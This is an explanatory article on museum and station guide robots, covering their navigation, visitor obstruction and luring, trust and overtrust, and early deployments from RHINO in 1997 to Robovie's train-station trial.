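# Guide robots in public places: what long deployments show about overtrust and misuse

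## What guide robots do, and what overtrust and misuse mean

A guide robot leads people to places or exhibits, or gives directions and explanations, in a public space. RHINO, the first museum guide robot, gave tours in Bonn in 1997, and museums, railway stations, airports and shopping malls have since tried many others. Osaka's metro company began testing a humanoid at Umeda Station on 31 August 2026, according to News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot*. The robot uses Google's language model Gemini to answer questions about transfers and nearby sights, and the company is looking for ways to cope with a staff shortage. In Sichuan, a robot named Xiaoxin works as a resident guide in two museums. *探索“AI+文旅”新模式， 文旅机器人“小芯”上岗博博会* (张, 2026) reports that it had more than 600,000 visitor encounters in a little over a year.

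Researchers who study such robots worry that people will follow a robot's instructions when they should not. They also have the rather opposite worry that people will block the robot, tease it, lure it off its route or hit it.

### A working day

Lindsey is an ordinary mobile guide robot in an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England. The University of Lincoln installed it in 2018, and by August 2023 it had started more than 15,000 interactions with visitors, according to the university's *Guiding Robot Guides* (2023). It has a touch screen, two speakers, a microphone and a head with movable eyes, and it offers four tours that the researchers devised with the museum's staff.

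A guide robot must know where it is before it can lead anyone. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999) describes the method used on RHINO. The robot's software assigns a probability to every position and heading on a stored map. If nobody enters a starting point, all positions begin equally likely. Each time a laser or sonar sensor returns a distance, the software multiplies the probability of each position by the chance of getting that reading there, then rescales the probabilities so they total 1. Suppose the robot could be in only two places, by the stairs or by the door, each with a probability of 50%, and a sensor detects a wall two metres to the left. If that reading would occur 60% of the time by the stairs and 20% of the time by the door, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. Because robots move imprecisely, each movement spreads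 the probability over more positions until new readings narrow it again.

All this assumes that what the robot's sensors detect depends only on its position. Crowds break this assumption because visitors standing close to the robot block its sensors' view of the walls. RHINO's software therefore used only the readings that made its position estimate more certain. This works while the estimate is roughly right, but a badly lost robot could, in principle, discard the readings that would correct its estimate.

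Guide robots also have to get through crowds, as cleaning robots do. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, collected six hours of video of cleaning robots in a large European airport. A robot that cannot predict people's paths without coming too close to them may stop, which roboticists call freezing. People nearby then stop too, since they cannot tell whether the robot is waiting for them. Pedestrians avoid walking through groups, and they recognise a parent and child as a pair even when the two are some distance apart. The airport robots could not recognise such pairs. Unlike a cleaning robot, a guide also has to keep its followers behind it.

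A guide robot's speech can be quite simple. *A Survey of Socially Interactive Robots* (Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn, 2002) observed that a museum tour is a short encounter in which a robot can acceptably treat everyone alike, and that recorded or scripted speech is sometimes enough. Language models now allow freer conversation, though often within a fixed structure. In the maritime museum trial of *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025), the robot greets a visitor, leads the way to two areas if the visitor agrees to a tour, and then goes wherever the visitor asks. It ends the tour after 120 seconds without interaction.

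*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide; HRI stands for human-robot interaction) describes how the robot Lindsey asks people for help when something goes wrong. After a bump, the software blocks the motors and the robot asks someone to give it a slight push, which releases the block once the software detects the movement. When obstacles hem the robot in, it asks visitors to drag it clear. When it has lost its position, it asks them to fetch a member of staff, who can return it to its charging station, where the position resets. A visitor who pushes the robot at its request is already acting on what it says, even before deciding whether to follow it.

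### Why public places are hard

*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) explains that Lindsey's visitors aren't told how to behave or what to expect, and can interrupt a tour or leave at any moment. Most of RHINO's users were complete novices, and a typical tour lasted less than ten minutes. So users have no time for training and little time to gain experience with the robot. Someone who asks a station robot for directions once sees it succeed or fail only once, and may not discover a failure until they reach the wrong platform.

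Many of the people around a robot never meant to use it and are just crossing the same floor. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 42 years of combined experience with such deployments, describes public sites as largely outside the researcher's control. For example, on a rainy day during a deployment in a university rotunda, people who would normally have passed through stood inside and waited. In the same deployment, one of the robot's motors overheated because nobody had tested the robot among so many people.

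Children also visit, often in school groups. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children discovering that they could play with a robot's sensors. Staff at Lincoln can close parts of the gallery to Lindsey during a school visit, since some teachers do not want the distraction. Some visitors of any age are hostile. Burgard and colleagues concluded from their days in the museum that a robot's safety must not depend on people cooperating with it.

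### Trust, reliance and two kinds of misuse

The standard vocabulary comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. They treat reliance as behaviour, which trust influences but does not fully determine. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is too little time or because the effort of switching it on outweighs the benefit.

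People may also follow a robot without trusting it, and this matters more for guide robots. They may do so because it is fun, because their children want to, or because they have nowhere else to be. Reliance therefore means acting on what a robot says or does, whatever one feels about it. Even a measured disposition to trust predicts behaviour poorly. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

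Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust, now more commonly called undertrust. They add that good trust is also specific to particular functions and moments. A visitor might reasonably trust a robot to reach the Roman gallery but doubt its answer about who built the wall.

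A stranger who spends ten minutes with a guide robot has little basis for judging how far to trust it. According to Lee and See, trust rests on three kinds of information: how well the machine has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A passenger at a station has no record of the robot's performance, cannot see its software, and can judge it only by the fact that the station put it there. Lee and See also note that a person's general inclination to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as experience builds up. Most visitors to a guide robot never get past the ambiguous stage, so researchers need some care when they apply to museum visitors a theory built on operators with months of practice.

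Researchers in public places can observe what visitors do far more easily than they can measure attitudes, so overtrust here means relying on a robot more than its abilities justify, and undertrust means relying on it less than they justify. Calibrated trust is reliance that fits both how often the robot is right and how serious a mistake would be.

"Misuse" is an awkward term because it has an older sense in research on automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use it to mean overreliance on automation, and they call the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". In an example of misuse from Lee and See, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Operators in some paper mills showed disuse when they rejected their automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse"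 for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how people will perform afterwards.

Writers on public robots mean nearly the opposite by "misuse" and "abuse". For them, misuse is using a robot for purposes its operator did not intend, such as luring it off its route. Robot abuse is hostile misuse, including persistent obstruction, insults, kicks and blows. The crew of the Royal Majesty trusted a machine too much, whereas a teenager who corners a museum robot to see what it will do may have judged its abilities quite accurately.

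### When following a robot pays

Whether reliance is excessive depends on what the person has at stake. Suppose a visitor asks the way, and following the robot saves 2 minutes if it is right and costs 10 if it is wrong, compared with finding the way unaided. If the robot is right with probability *p*, the average gain from following is

2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10 minutes.

This is positive only when *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%. In general, if a correct answer gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, following the answer is worthwhile on average when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*).

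If a visitor believes the robot is right 95% of the time when it is right only 70% of the time, they follow it expecting to gain 1.4 minutes per request but lose 1.6 on average. A visitor who refuses a robot that is right 95% of the time forgoes an average gain of 1.4 minutes per request, and probably never finds out, because nobody sees where the robot would have led.

A wrong belief does harm only when the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Someone who believes 95% when the truth is 90% overestimates the robot but still gains 0.8 minutes per request by following it. Someone who believes 85% when the truth is 80% overestimates it by the same amount but loses 0.4 minutes per request.

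The threshold also depends on the person. If a wrong answer would make a passenger miss a train and wait an hour, the robot must be right about 97% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, relying on it would make sense for the tourist but not for the passenger.

When a mistake could kill, the accuracy needed to justify following the robot is close to 100%. If a death loses forty years of life, or about 21 million minutes, and a correct robot saves the same 2 minutes, following is worthwhile only if the robot errs less than about once in ten million requests. This calculation applies to someone who already knows a safe way out. For someone who doesn't, a correct robot can also save their life. If that person would have a 30% chance of escaping alone, and a wrong turn is certainly fatal, following is better as soon as the robot is right more than 30% of the time. How to interpret the evacuation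 that researchers staged in 2016 to see whether people would follow a robot therefore depends largely on what those people knew about the exits.

The approach has a precedent in research on automation. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers an expected-value criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, based on how likely each is to make an error and how good or bad each outcome would be. Because the person's error rate matters too, a visitor with a poor sense of direction should accept a less accurate robot than a visitor who navigates well.

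### What each kind of evidence can show

To judge whether someone relies too much on a guide robot, a researcher would need to know how often the robot is right, what the person believes about it, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the person followed it. No single method provides all of this information.

Operating logs run for months and cover everyone, including people who would never agree to an interview. *Are you still with me?* (2020), an earlier paper on the Lincoln museum project, uses two common measures: total system lifetime, which is how long the robot was available for autonomous operation, and autonomy percentage, which is the share of its permitted time that it spent actively on tasks. Neither measures whether visitors learned anything or arrived anywhere. The logs also don't record motives. If nobody answers Lindsey's prompt for a minute, the software records the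 visitors as having left, whether they were bored or short of time. The log entry for a pressed emergency button is also the same whether a child pressed it for fun or an adult pressed it out of fright.

Direct observation can recover some of that. Video lets Brown and colleagues follow an encounter moment by moment and see who slowed down for whom. Their research tradition deliberately favors detail over breadth, and the cleaning staff who deployed the robots partly determined what the researchers filmed. Six hours of such video is good evidence that a kind of trouble exists and of how it unfolds, but weak evidence of how often it occurs. A visible researcher with a camera may well deter rougher visitors.

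Interviews record attitudes, which logs and cameras do not. When Burgard and colleagues interviewed museum visitors, most gave more weight to the robot's ability to interact than to its ability to navigate. This helps designers but provides little evidence about reliance, because a person describing a robot afterwards is not deciding whether to follow it.

A field experiment compares conditions in a real public place, such as two wordings of the same request. The participants are ordinary visitors, and because researchers control the difference between conditions, they can tell what caused a change in behaviour. But these experiments usually last hours or days, while the robot is still a novelty, and researchers cannot ethically direct people somewhere dangerous to test whether they comply.

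Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by staging the danger. The researcher can fix how often the robot is wrong and give participants a reason to doubt it. A test for overtrust needs both conditions, which operators of working robots try to prevent. But participants know somebody is responsible for them, so a person who follows a faulty robot down a university corridor may be relying on the university rather than the robot. Such an experiment can show that people will follow a bad robot under those conditions, but not how many would do so in a station on an ordinary day.

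Liang and colleagues point out that researchers have little incentive to publish negative results or lessons learned, so failures in public deployments circulate as anecdotes and other groups repeat the same mistakes. They add that most reported deployments come from Western and industrialised countries.

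## 1997 to 2002: the first museum guides and the visitors who tested them

The first guide robots worked in museums and exhibitions, and their builders wrote mainly about navigation. The builders mentioned what visitors did to the robots in passing, in remarks about stools, staircases and emergency buttons, and usually without saying how often it happened.

RHINO operated in the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in May 1997, and *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (Burgard, Cremers et al., 1998) gives its operating record. Several of the same researchers then built Minerva, which gave 620 tours in a Smithsonian museum in 1998 (Thrun, Beetz et al., 2000, *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*). The Carnegie Museum of Natural History in Pittsburgh kept a robot named Chips in its Dinosaur Hall from May 1998 until 2002. The largest project was Robox,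 a group of 11 robots at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition (Siegwart, Arras et al., 2003, *Robox at Expo.02*).

| Robot | Place and year | Time in operation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHINO | Deutsches Museum Bonn, 1997 | 47 hours in 6 days | 18.6 km |
| Minerva | Smithsonian, 1998 | about 94 hours in 2 weeks | 44 km |
| Chips | Carnegie Museum of Natural History, 1998–2002 | just under 4 years | over 500 km |
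| Robox (11 robots) | Expo.02, 2002 | 13,313 hours in 159 days | 3,315 km |

Only Chips ran for years, mostly without researchers present. The RHINO and Minerva deployments ended before anyone could get used to the robots, and Robox worked in a staffed pavilion.

### Luring RHINO towards the stairs

RHINO weighed about 136 kg and drove at up to 80 centimetres a second among expensive, easily damaged exhibits. It could not detect some of them, because laser light passes through glass cases, sonar gives unreliable readings on smooth surfaces, and some exhibits stood on metal plates lower than the robot's lowest sensor. There was also a staircase outside its area.

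Visitors often tried to make the robot leave the exhibition area for other parts of the museum, and Burgard and colleagues describe people who kept blocking its way to do this. The trick exploited the robot's ability to find detours. For every free square on its floor map, the software calculated the distance to the next exhibit, and the robot drove towards squares with smaller distances. When stools or people closed a passage, the software revised the map and recalculated the route, usually in less than a second. Anyone who noticed that the robot turned away from blocked passages could therefore steer it to some extent.

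The team's defence was a set of obstacles that existed only on the map. One researcher had spent a week drawing a map of the museum by hand, including the things the sensors would miss. As the robot drove, the software estimated its most probable position and calculated the distance from there to the nearest undetectable obstacle. It passed these distances to the collision-avoidance program as "virtual" sensor readings, alongside the real ones. The team marked the edge of the permitted area in the same way, so the program treated an open doorway out of the exhibition much like a wall.

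The collision-avoidance program chose a forward speed and a turning speed four times a second. It ruled out speeds at which the robot could not stop in time, given its inertia and motor strength, then chose from the rest according to how well they brought the robot nearer its target and kept it moving fast. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle at distance *d*, with braking rate *a*, the highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). Suppose RHINO could brake at 50 centimetres per second squared and the stairs began 30 centimetres ahead, while the laser detected only a wall 6 metres away. With the laser reading alone, the limit would be 245 centimetres a second, far above the robot's top speed. With the virtual reading of 30 centimetres, the limit is about 55, and it falls to zero as the robot reaches the edge.

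Visitors could block every other direction and the barrier would still stop RHINO at the edge of the stairs, because they could not move it with their bodies or the furniture. However, the barrier's position depended on the robot's estimate of its own location. If that estimate put the robot a metre further from the stairs than it was, the barrier was off by a metre too. Crowds could cause this error. RHINO's filter for sensor readings handled most of the problem, and the software also let through a few readings at random so that the robot could recover if it was badly lost.

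The robot's position estimate was consistently within 15 centimetres of the true position at 118 randomly chosen reference points, against a safety margin of 30 centimetres. The team knew of one occasion in six days when the error exceeded the margin, after the robot had lost part of its sensing.

A more cautious version of the software was not ready in time for Bonn. It takes into account every position the robot might be in and picks a virtual distance that has a 99% chance of being shorter than the true one. If the software gave a 90% chance that the robot was 3 metres from the stairs, an 8% chance that it was 2 metres away and a 2% chance that it was 80 centimetres away, the Bonn version would have used 3 metres. The later version would not use even 2 metres, because there would be a 2% chance that the stairs were nearer. It would use a distance just under 80 centimetres, and the robot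 would slow down. The robot therefore keeps further from the stairs when its position is uncertain.

Burgard and colleagues report that RHINO withstood every attempt by visitors to force it out of its area, but they do not say how many attempts there were. The robot had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. Only one came from the software, because the position estimate was not accurate enough. The others came from hardware faults, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time, and from gaps in the hand-drawn map. RHINO also fulfilled 99.75% of 2,400 tour requests from museum visitors and people on the web. It missed six, mostly because of battery changes. This rate measures whether the robot completed its tours, so visitors who left halfway through would not lower it.

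Siegwart and colleagues gave Robox 20 "ghost points", invisible barriers at the pavilion's entrance and exit that worked on the same principle as RHINO's. Chips, by contrast, could move only along approved routes, which made it much harder to lure than RHINO. A person standing on the route could still delay it, and according to Carnegie Museums' *Closer Look*, it stopped when an excited visitor got in its path.

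### The horn, the moods and the people in the way

When people blocked RHINO's path, it sounded a horn, and most of them moved. But some blocked the robot on purpose to hear the horn, which Burgard and colleagues described as an acoustic "reward".

The horn signalled to visitors that the robot needed to get past and that it had detected them. In a paper for Arras and Burgard's workshop volume *Robots in Exhibitions* (2002), Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on Chips, explained why being noticed appealed to visitors. The Pittsburgh team attracted people most successfully by having the robot show that it was aware of them. A robot that turned to face someone and said "Hello" almost always surprised and enthralled them. Visitors could get the same pleasure from the horn whenever they wanted, but only by standing in the robot's way.

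Minerva smiled while its path was clear. If someone blocked it, it stopped smiling and asked to get by, and if the person stayed, its manner worsened in steps until it spoke in an angry voice. When the path cleared, it smiled again. Engineers call a program like this, with a few states and fixed rules for moving between them, a state machine. The moods were a way of managing crowds. Whether such displays deceive people became a separate dispute once robots could hold conversations.

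Moods that escalate in steps have an advantage over a horn, because polite visitors move long before the robot sounds angry. They may also give mischievous visitors a reason to keep blocking the robot. Comparing Minerva with RHINO does not show which effect was stronger. Minerva covered about 0.47 kilometres per hour of operation, roughly 18% more than RHINO's 0.40, but its top speed was 163 centimetres a second, twice RHINO's. It also had newer software and worked in a different building and country, among different people. To find out what the moods did, a team would have to run one robot in one hall, switch the moods on and off in alternate hours, and time how long people took to step aside.

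The Pittsburgh team also programmed moods into Chips and its sister robot Sweetlips, which gave tours of the museum's wildlife hall. The moods shifted over the course of the day, but visitors stayed for only minutes and never saw them change. For Joe Historybot, a third robot that welcomed visitors to a history museum in the same city, the team replaced the moods with simple reactions to what was happening at that moment. Anyone who stood in front of Joe for too long heard "This isn't the Parkway and you're not PennDOT!", a joke about a local motorway and the state's transport department.

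Robox's designers built the reactions into the tour. The robot normally followed a fixed sequence of stops, but if visitors blocked it, the software interrupted the sequence and played a scene showing that the robot had detected what they were doing. When someone held it up by pressing on a bumper, it uttered what Siegwart and colleagues call "friendly menaces". They observed that many visitors found these scenes more appealing than the prepared tour because they showed that the robot was aware of them, so visitors were rewarded for getting in the way, as they had been in Bonn.

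### Learning to draw a crowd

Minerva's designers also used reinforcement learning to teach the robot how to attract people. In this method, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each and comes to prefer those that have earned the most. Minerva tried different expressions and sounds, and its reward was higher the nearer people came. In 201 trials of about a minute each, Thrun and colleagues found that friendly behaviour earned the highest rewards.

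The result is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. The trials add up to under three and a half hours out of about 94, and the robot divided them among all the behaviours it was comparing. People also approach for reasons unrelated to the robot's face, such as the arrival of a school class, and with so few trials one busy quarter of an hour could favour whichever behaviour the robot was using at the time. Drawing people close also helps only while the robot is gathering an audience, because once the tour begins, those people block its path.

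In Bonn, RHINO's team estimated that more than 90% of the museum's visitors followed the robot for at least part of a tour, and children often followed it for over an hour. The museum's director credited the robot with raising attendance by at least half. All of this happened within six days, when the robot was a novelty and had presumably drawn some of the visitors to the museum.

Nourbakhsh's paper in Arras and Burgard's volume suggests that such enthusiasm is typical of places of entertainment. In shopping centres and office buildings, people have appointments and little time for an unusual machine, and they react far less strongly. The paper gives no figures for this. If it is right, museum results overstate both the attention and the mischief that a robot would get in a railway station, where most people are trying to catch a train.

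Attracting people was much easier than keeping them. Chips played two-minute video clips, and the team learned that long presentations were certain to drive an audience away. Short answers mixed with questions held people better. Sweetlips therefore let visitors help choose the theme of a tour, and Joe answered questions and asked some of its own as a game. Because the halls were noisy and a crowd usually stood around the robot, the team concluded that a robot should always show its words on a screen as well as speak them.

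### Four years in Dinosaur Hall

In *An Affective Mobile Robot Educator with a Full-time Job*, Nourbakhsh, Bobenage and colleagues (1999) describe a nine-month trial of Chips, then called Sage. They say they created the robot's educational content and personality with the museum's education and exhibits staff. The robot found its way with a single colour camera and artificial landmarks placed in the hall. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Sage* page, it had 48 sonar sensors, and touch sensors covered its lower half. It recharged by plugging itself into a wall socket, which it lined up with to within 1.5 millimetres.

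Nourbakhsh wrote that anyone who interviews the maintenance staff of a large museum will learn that "people are basically destructive". Some visitors are malicious, but the damage more often comes from curious people trying to understand an exhibit. Curious visitors pushed the robots off course to see whether they would recover, and pressed the big red emergency button to see what would happen.

The team also noticed that the same visitor could treat the robot as a person at one moment and a machine at another. Most people treated it as a person by default, stepping out of its path and answering when it spoke. When they became curious about how it worked, they treated it as a machine and stood rudely in its way to get a reaction. Nourbakhsh theorised that people adopt whichever attitude suits what they want at the time. If so, a person who blocks a robot may have nothing against it, which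 fits the Bonn visitors and the horn. Later studies of children who hit robots described harsher behaviour.

The engineers treated a pressed emergency button as one more fault, like a flat battery or a broken video player, and did not try to change how visitors behaved. After each task the software checked the result, and if something had gone wrong, it reset the device and tried again. This greatly reduced the number of failures. When a reset did not work, the robot sent a message to a staff member's pager. By the end of the second year, the robots themselves detected nearly every failure, and they ran for an average of 72 to 216 hours between failures. Because they could detect failures and page staff, no one had to watch them, which made years of operation affordable.

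The robots nevertheless stopped work in early 2002. The museum's director, Jay Apt, had championed them, and after he retired no other executive did. Running them cost the museum more than $10,000 a year in labour and parts, mostly for new batteries every three months. Mobot, the company the team had founded to sell such robots, asked about $200,000 for a complete system, which only a handful of museums could afford. After the dot-com crash, it could not find investors to support it through years of slow sales. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) presents the ending as a cautionary tale.

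Novelty also played a part, as the staff lost interest in the robot. Most museum visitors are new each day, so a robot can keep surprising them for years, but directors and guards see it every morning. Nourbakhsh wrote that they eventually stopped finding the robot a curiosity and felt only relief when it was removed. Researchers who look for a novelty effect among visitors could easily miss this, even though the staff decided whether the robot stayed.

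### Robox and its 686,000 visitors

The hall at Expo.02 covered about 315 square metres and held nine tour-guide robots, a robot photographer and a robot that played a poet. Around 500 people came through each hour, and staff at the entrance controlled how many went in. The robots ran for up to 12 hours a day from May to October.

Siegwart and colleagues encountered no serious vandalism, but visitors found the foam bumpers and the emergency button very attractive and tested them very frequently over the five months. Visitors typically provoked the collisions that occurred. The team never saw a robot cause a dangerous situation, even near small children or elderly and disabled people. Several layers of protection explain this. Eight bumpers surrounded the base, and a separate circuit held the robot below a maximum speed, checked that the main computer responded to every bumper contact, and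 halted the robot if that computer stopped communicating for 200 milliseconds.

The robots sometimes lost track of their position, most often because pavilion staff had pushed or turned them by hand to free them from a jam with visitors. The second most frequent cause was visitors who had seen the staff do this and copied them, though no one had told them it was allowed. In the team's survey of 206 visitors, 21% said they had learned what the robot's four buttons did by copying others, so people were also picking up proper use this way.

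Robox could often recover at once in the middle of a crowd, because its software looked for straight lines such as walls, which groups of people do not usually form. Other faults were common. In the first weeks, a robot ran for less than an hour on average before something failed. After the first four weeks, the average was 8.6 hours, or about one problem per robot per day and around ten a day across the hall. Most were crashes of the computer that handled speech and buttons, which did not affect the driving. The robots therefore needed people on hand throughout, and the presence of these people may partly explain the lack of vandalism.

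The robots had less authority as guides than their designers had hoped. This is one of the largest early records of public contact with robots, and the common problem in it was that people followed the robots too little. Visitors preferred playing with a robot to following it, and some were impatient and unwilling to do as it asked. The team varied the tour from two stops to ten without any noticeable effect on how long people stayed, since visitors moved on to the next robot or remained with the one they had.

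### What visitors believed

Thrun and colleagues asked 63 visitors what level of intelligence they would attribute to Minerva, and 36.9% compared it to a human's. No whole number of people out of 63 comes to 36.9%, so the percentage must rest on a different count of answers, perhaps because some people gave two or none. Even if the figure is right, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The comparison is also hard to interpret, since some visitors may have meant that the robot could think, and others that it talked and pulled faces. The poll also measured visitors' attitudes to the robot, not whether they relied on it.

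In Pittsburgh, outside evaluators tested what people had learned from Chips. Adults answered an average of 46% of six questions correctly before a tour and 75% afterwards. The share who knew that dinosaurs had not all lived in the same period rose from 50% to 92%, but the share who knew whether every bone in the hall was real rose only from 36% to 52%. Visitors had evidently accepted much of what the robot told them, and their trust was justified because museum staff had helped to write it. The test could not detect overtrust, because the robot never told anyone anything false. It also did not include visitors who had toured with a human guide, so we don't know whether a person would have taught them more. The evaluators did find that 40% of visitors stayed with a human guide for half an hour or more, compared with 4% for Chips.

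Arras and Burgard pointed out in the introduction to their volume that a robot's poor performance may go unnoticed at an exhibition, and that a breakdown can even become part of the exhibition's message. Engineers therefore get thousands of hours of testing at little risk. But the low stakes are a serious weakness for a study of reliance, because a visitor whom a robot leads to the wrong exhibit loses only a minute and may enjoy what they see there.

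The Expo.02 survey is the closest this period comes to measuring reliance on robots where mistakes would matter. Over 70% of the visitors said they would not hesitate to ask such a robot for information or help in a supermarket or railway station. Only about 12% had found the robots really interactive, but people can want information from a robot without expecting conversation. Siegwart and colleagues suspected that the figure was low because they had limited the interaction to keep the crowd moving. They suggested that visitors were willing to ask because they liked the robot's appearance and character, which is not evidence that its directions would be correct. The visitors were also predicting their own behaviour after an enjoyable quarter of an hour or so in a pavilion where the robot explained exhibits right in front of them, and none had yet followed its directions through a station.

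## From 2003: talking robots, hidden operators and the dispute over deception

The museum robots mostly recited prepared texts, and visitors responded by pressing buttons. From 2003 researchers also built robots that people could question in their own words, first at a reception desk at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and later in a railway station and a shopping mall in Japan. The software understood these questions poorly. The Carnegie Mellon team gave its robot a fictional life story so that people would enjoy talking to it even when it was not much use. The researchers in Japan had a person take over when the robot got stuck, and did not tell visitors. Both practices could give people false beliefs about the robots, and philosophers still disagree about when that is wrong.

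### A receptionist with a life story

Carnegie Mellon installed Valerie, its first "roboceptionist", in November 2003 in a booth near the entrance of a university building. Valerie had a face on a 15-inch screen that turned towards people, a laser that detected them approaching, and a synthetic voice. Visitors typed their questions, and the robot could look up someone's office, give directions around the campus and report the weather. A male character called Tank replaced Valerie in October 2005. In 2008 a third robot, Hala, which used Arabic and English, was installed at the university's campus in Qatar.

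The designers wanted what animators call a believable character, meaning one that gives an illusion of life, not one that is honest (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, *Believable Robot Characters*, 2011). Staff and students from the university's School of Drama wrote a biography for each robot, with three or four story lines that ran through the academic year. Valerie was in her mid-twenties, had trouble with her mother and her boyfriend, and wanted to be a lounge singer. Tank had worked for the CIA. The software stored each fact with its dates, so when asked about her boyfriend, Valerie gave the answer that applied that week. A robot with a date scripted for Saturday might start talking about it nervously three days before.

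Valerie and Tank also had moods. Each event in the story raised or lowered the robot's mood, most strongly on the day it happened, and the effect then faded. A good mood strengthened happy expressions and weakened angry ones. Admiration improved an already good mood, while swearing at the robot made any mood worse. When nobody was nearby, the robot sometimes pretended to take a phone call. It could also pause before an answer, or announce that it was looking something up, to suggest that answering took effort.

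The team was more cautious about the robot's abilities. It gave the early characters simple cartoon faces to avoid raising expectations that the software could not meet. Valerie's software could not interpret about a quarter of what people typed, and her standard reply to those inputs sounded snide. People got this reply so often that it shaped their opinion of her more than her biography did.

*Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (Kirby, Broz and colleagues, 2005) reports that many visitors were still using Valerie daily after nine months, but that few conversations lasted more than 30 seconds. Nine months is long enough for novelty to wear off, so the continued use suggests that novelty was not the only attraction. The short conversations may mean that the robot did its job, since someone who wants a room number needs no more than half a minute, but they also suggest that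 most people heard little of the story lines.

### What people typed

Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, in *Receptionist or Information Kiosk*, analysed 1,180 conversations that Tank had with people in March and April 2008. The paper gives the period as five and a half months in one place and five and a half weeks in another. Weeks must be right, because the robot averaged 43 conversations a day and would have reached 1,180 in about 27 days, which is about the number of working days in five and a half weeks.

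Almost exactly half of the conversations (585) began with a greeting such as "Hi". These lasted 78 seconds on average, and the others lasted 31. Lee and colleagues suggest that people bring familiar habits to the robot, with some treating it like a human receptionist, making small talk and saying goodbye, and others treating it like an information kiosk. The percentages in the table are shares of conversations, and the table leaves out people who said hello and left at once and people who typed only insults or nonsense.

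| Behaviour | Began with a greeting | No greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Made small talk | 22% | 3% |
| Thanked the robot | 16% | 7% |
| Said goodbye | 21% | 11% |
| Asked intrusive questions | 5% | 10% |
| Typed insults | 3% | 4% |
| Typed nonsense | 6% | 5% |
| Asked for practical information | 50% | 52% |

The analysis excluded 110 conversations, 9% of the total, that consisted only of insults or nonsense. None of them began with a greeting, so leaving them out made the rates of insults and nonsense look similar for people who greeted the robot and people who didn't. With them included, between 23% and 26% of the people who did not greet the robot typed insults or nonsense, compared with 5% to 7% of those who did. (The ranges allow for people who typed both.) Greeting the robot is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether someone will be rude to it, but it probably doesn't cause the politeness,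 since polite people may simply greet everything. The researchers filmed the booth for a week the following year and found no link between greeting and gender, age or whether the person had company.

Not all of this was necessarily abuse. A string of random letters may come from a child at the keyboard or from an adult who wants to see how the robot responds. The logs can't show who typed what, or how often the same person came back, because only 2% to 3% of people swiped their identity cards. They are still better evidence than a laboratory study in one respect, because nobody was watching. Simmons and colleagues mention foul language, personal questions and marriage proposals, which they think are less likely in a laboratory, where people know they are being recorded.

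In more than a third of the logged conversations, people asked where a place, person or event was. Nobody recorded whether they then followed the robot's directions, so the logs provide limited evidence about reliance.

### How Robovie decided to call a person

Researchers at ATR, an institute in Kyoto, let people speak to their robot instead of typing. *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, by Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, describes a six-day trial at a railway terminus with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid 120 centimetres tall. Pressure sensors in the floor detected where people stood, and the robot could approach and greet them, ask where they were going and point the way to any of 38 nearby places.

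The speech recogniser had identified over 90% of words correctly in laboratory noise, but in the station it got only 334 of 1,571 utterances (21.3%) right. Noise was partly to blame, but the software was also limited to about 100 words and a few ways of combining them, and only 51.3% of what visitors said fitted those patterns. It could handle a request for the route to Kyoto, but might fail if the visitor worded the request slightly differently.

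A robot has no obvious way to detect that it has misunderstood someone, so Shiomi and colleagues programmed theirs to look for indirect signs. It called the operator if a motor was overloaded, if something pressed on a touch sensor for more than five seconds, or if the recogniser picked up a phrase such as "That's not right". People who got a useless answer usually walked off without complaining, so the team added rules about the course of the conversation. The robot also called for help if it had offered directions twice and heard no reply, if it had gone through more than ten actions, such as handshakes and small talk, without getting to directions, or if it had offered directions three or more times running.

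A call turned part of the operator's screen red. The operator, who had six camera views and the sound from the robot's microphone, then chose an action from a menu, such as giving directions to the bus stop, and the robot spoke and pointed by itself. Once the visitor left, the software controlled the robot again. The operator did not follow the conversations between calls, so the researchers could test whether the rules worked.

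In time slots when the robot had no operator, it gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors, compared with 68.1% of 91 visitors when it could call for help. A visitor counted as a success if the robot correctly described the way to at least one place. Nobody followed visitors to see whether they arrived.

Shiomi and colleagues also counted the occasions when the robot needed help, which they defined as a visitor looking at it in silence for ten seconds after it had spoken, or asking the way twice. The robot called the operator before the conversation ended in 72 of these 85 cases (84.7%), but within ten seconds in only 32 (37.6%). The delay mattered because most of the remaining failures were visitors who left before the operator took over. False alarms were rare, at 23 of the 490 occasions when nobody needed help.

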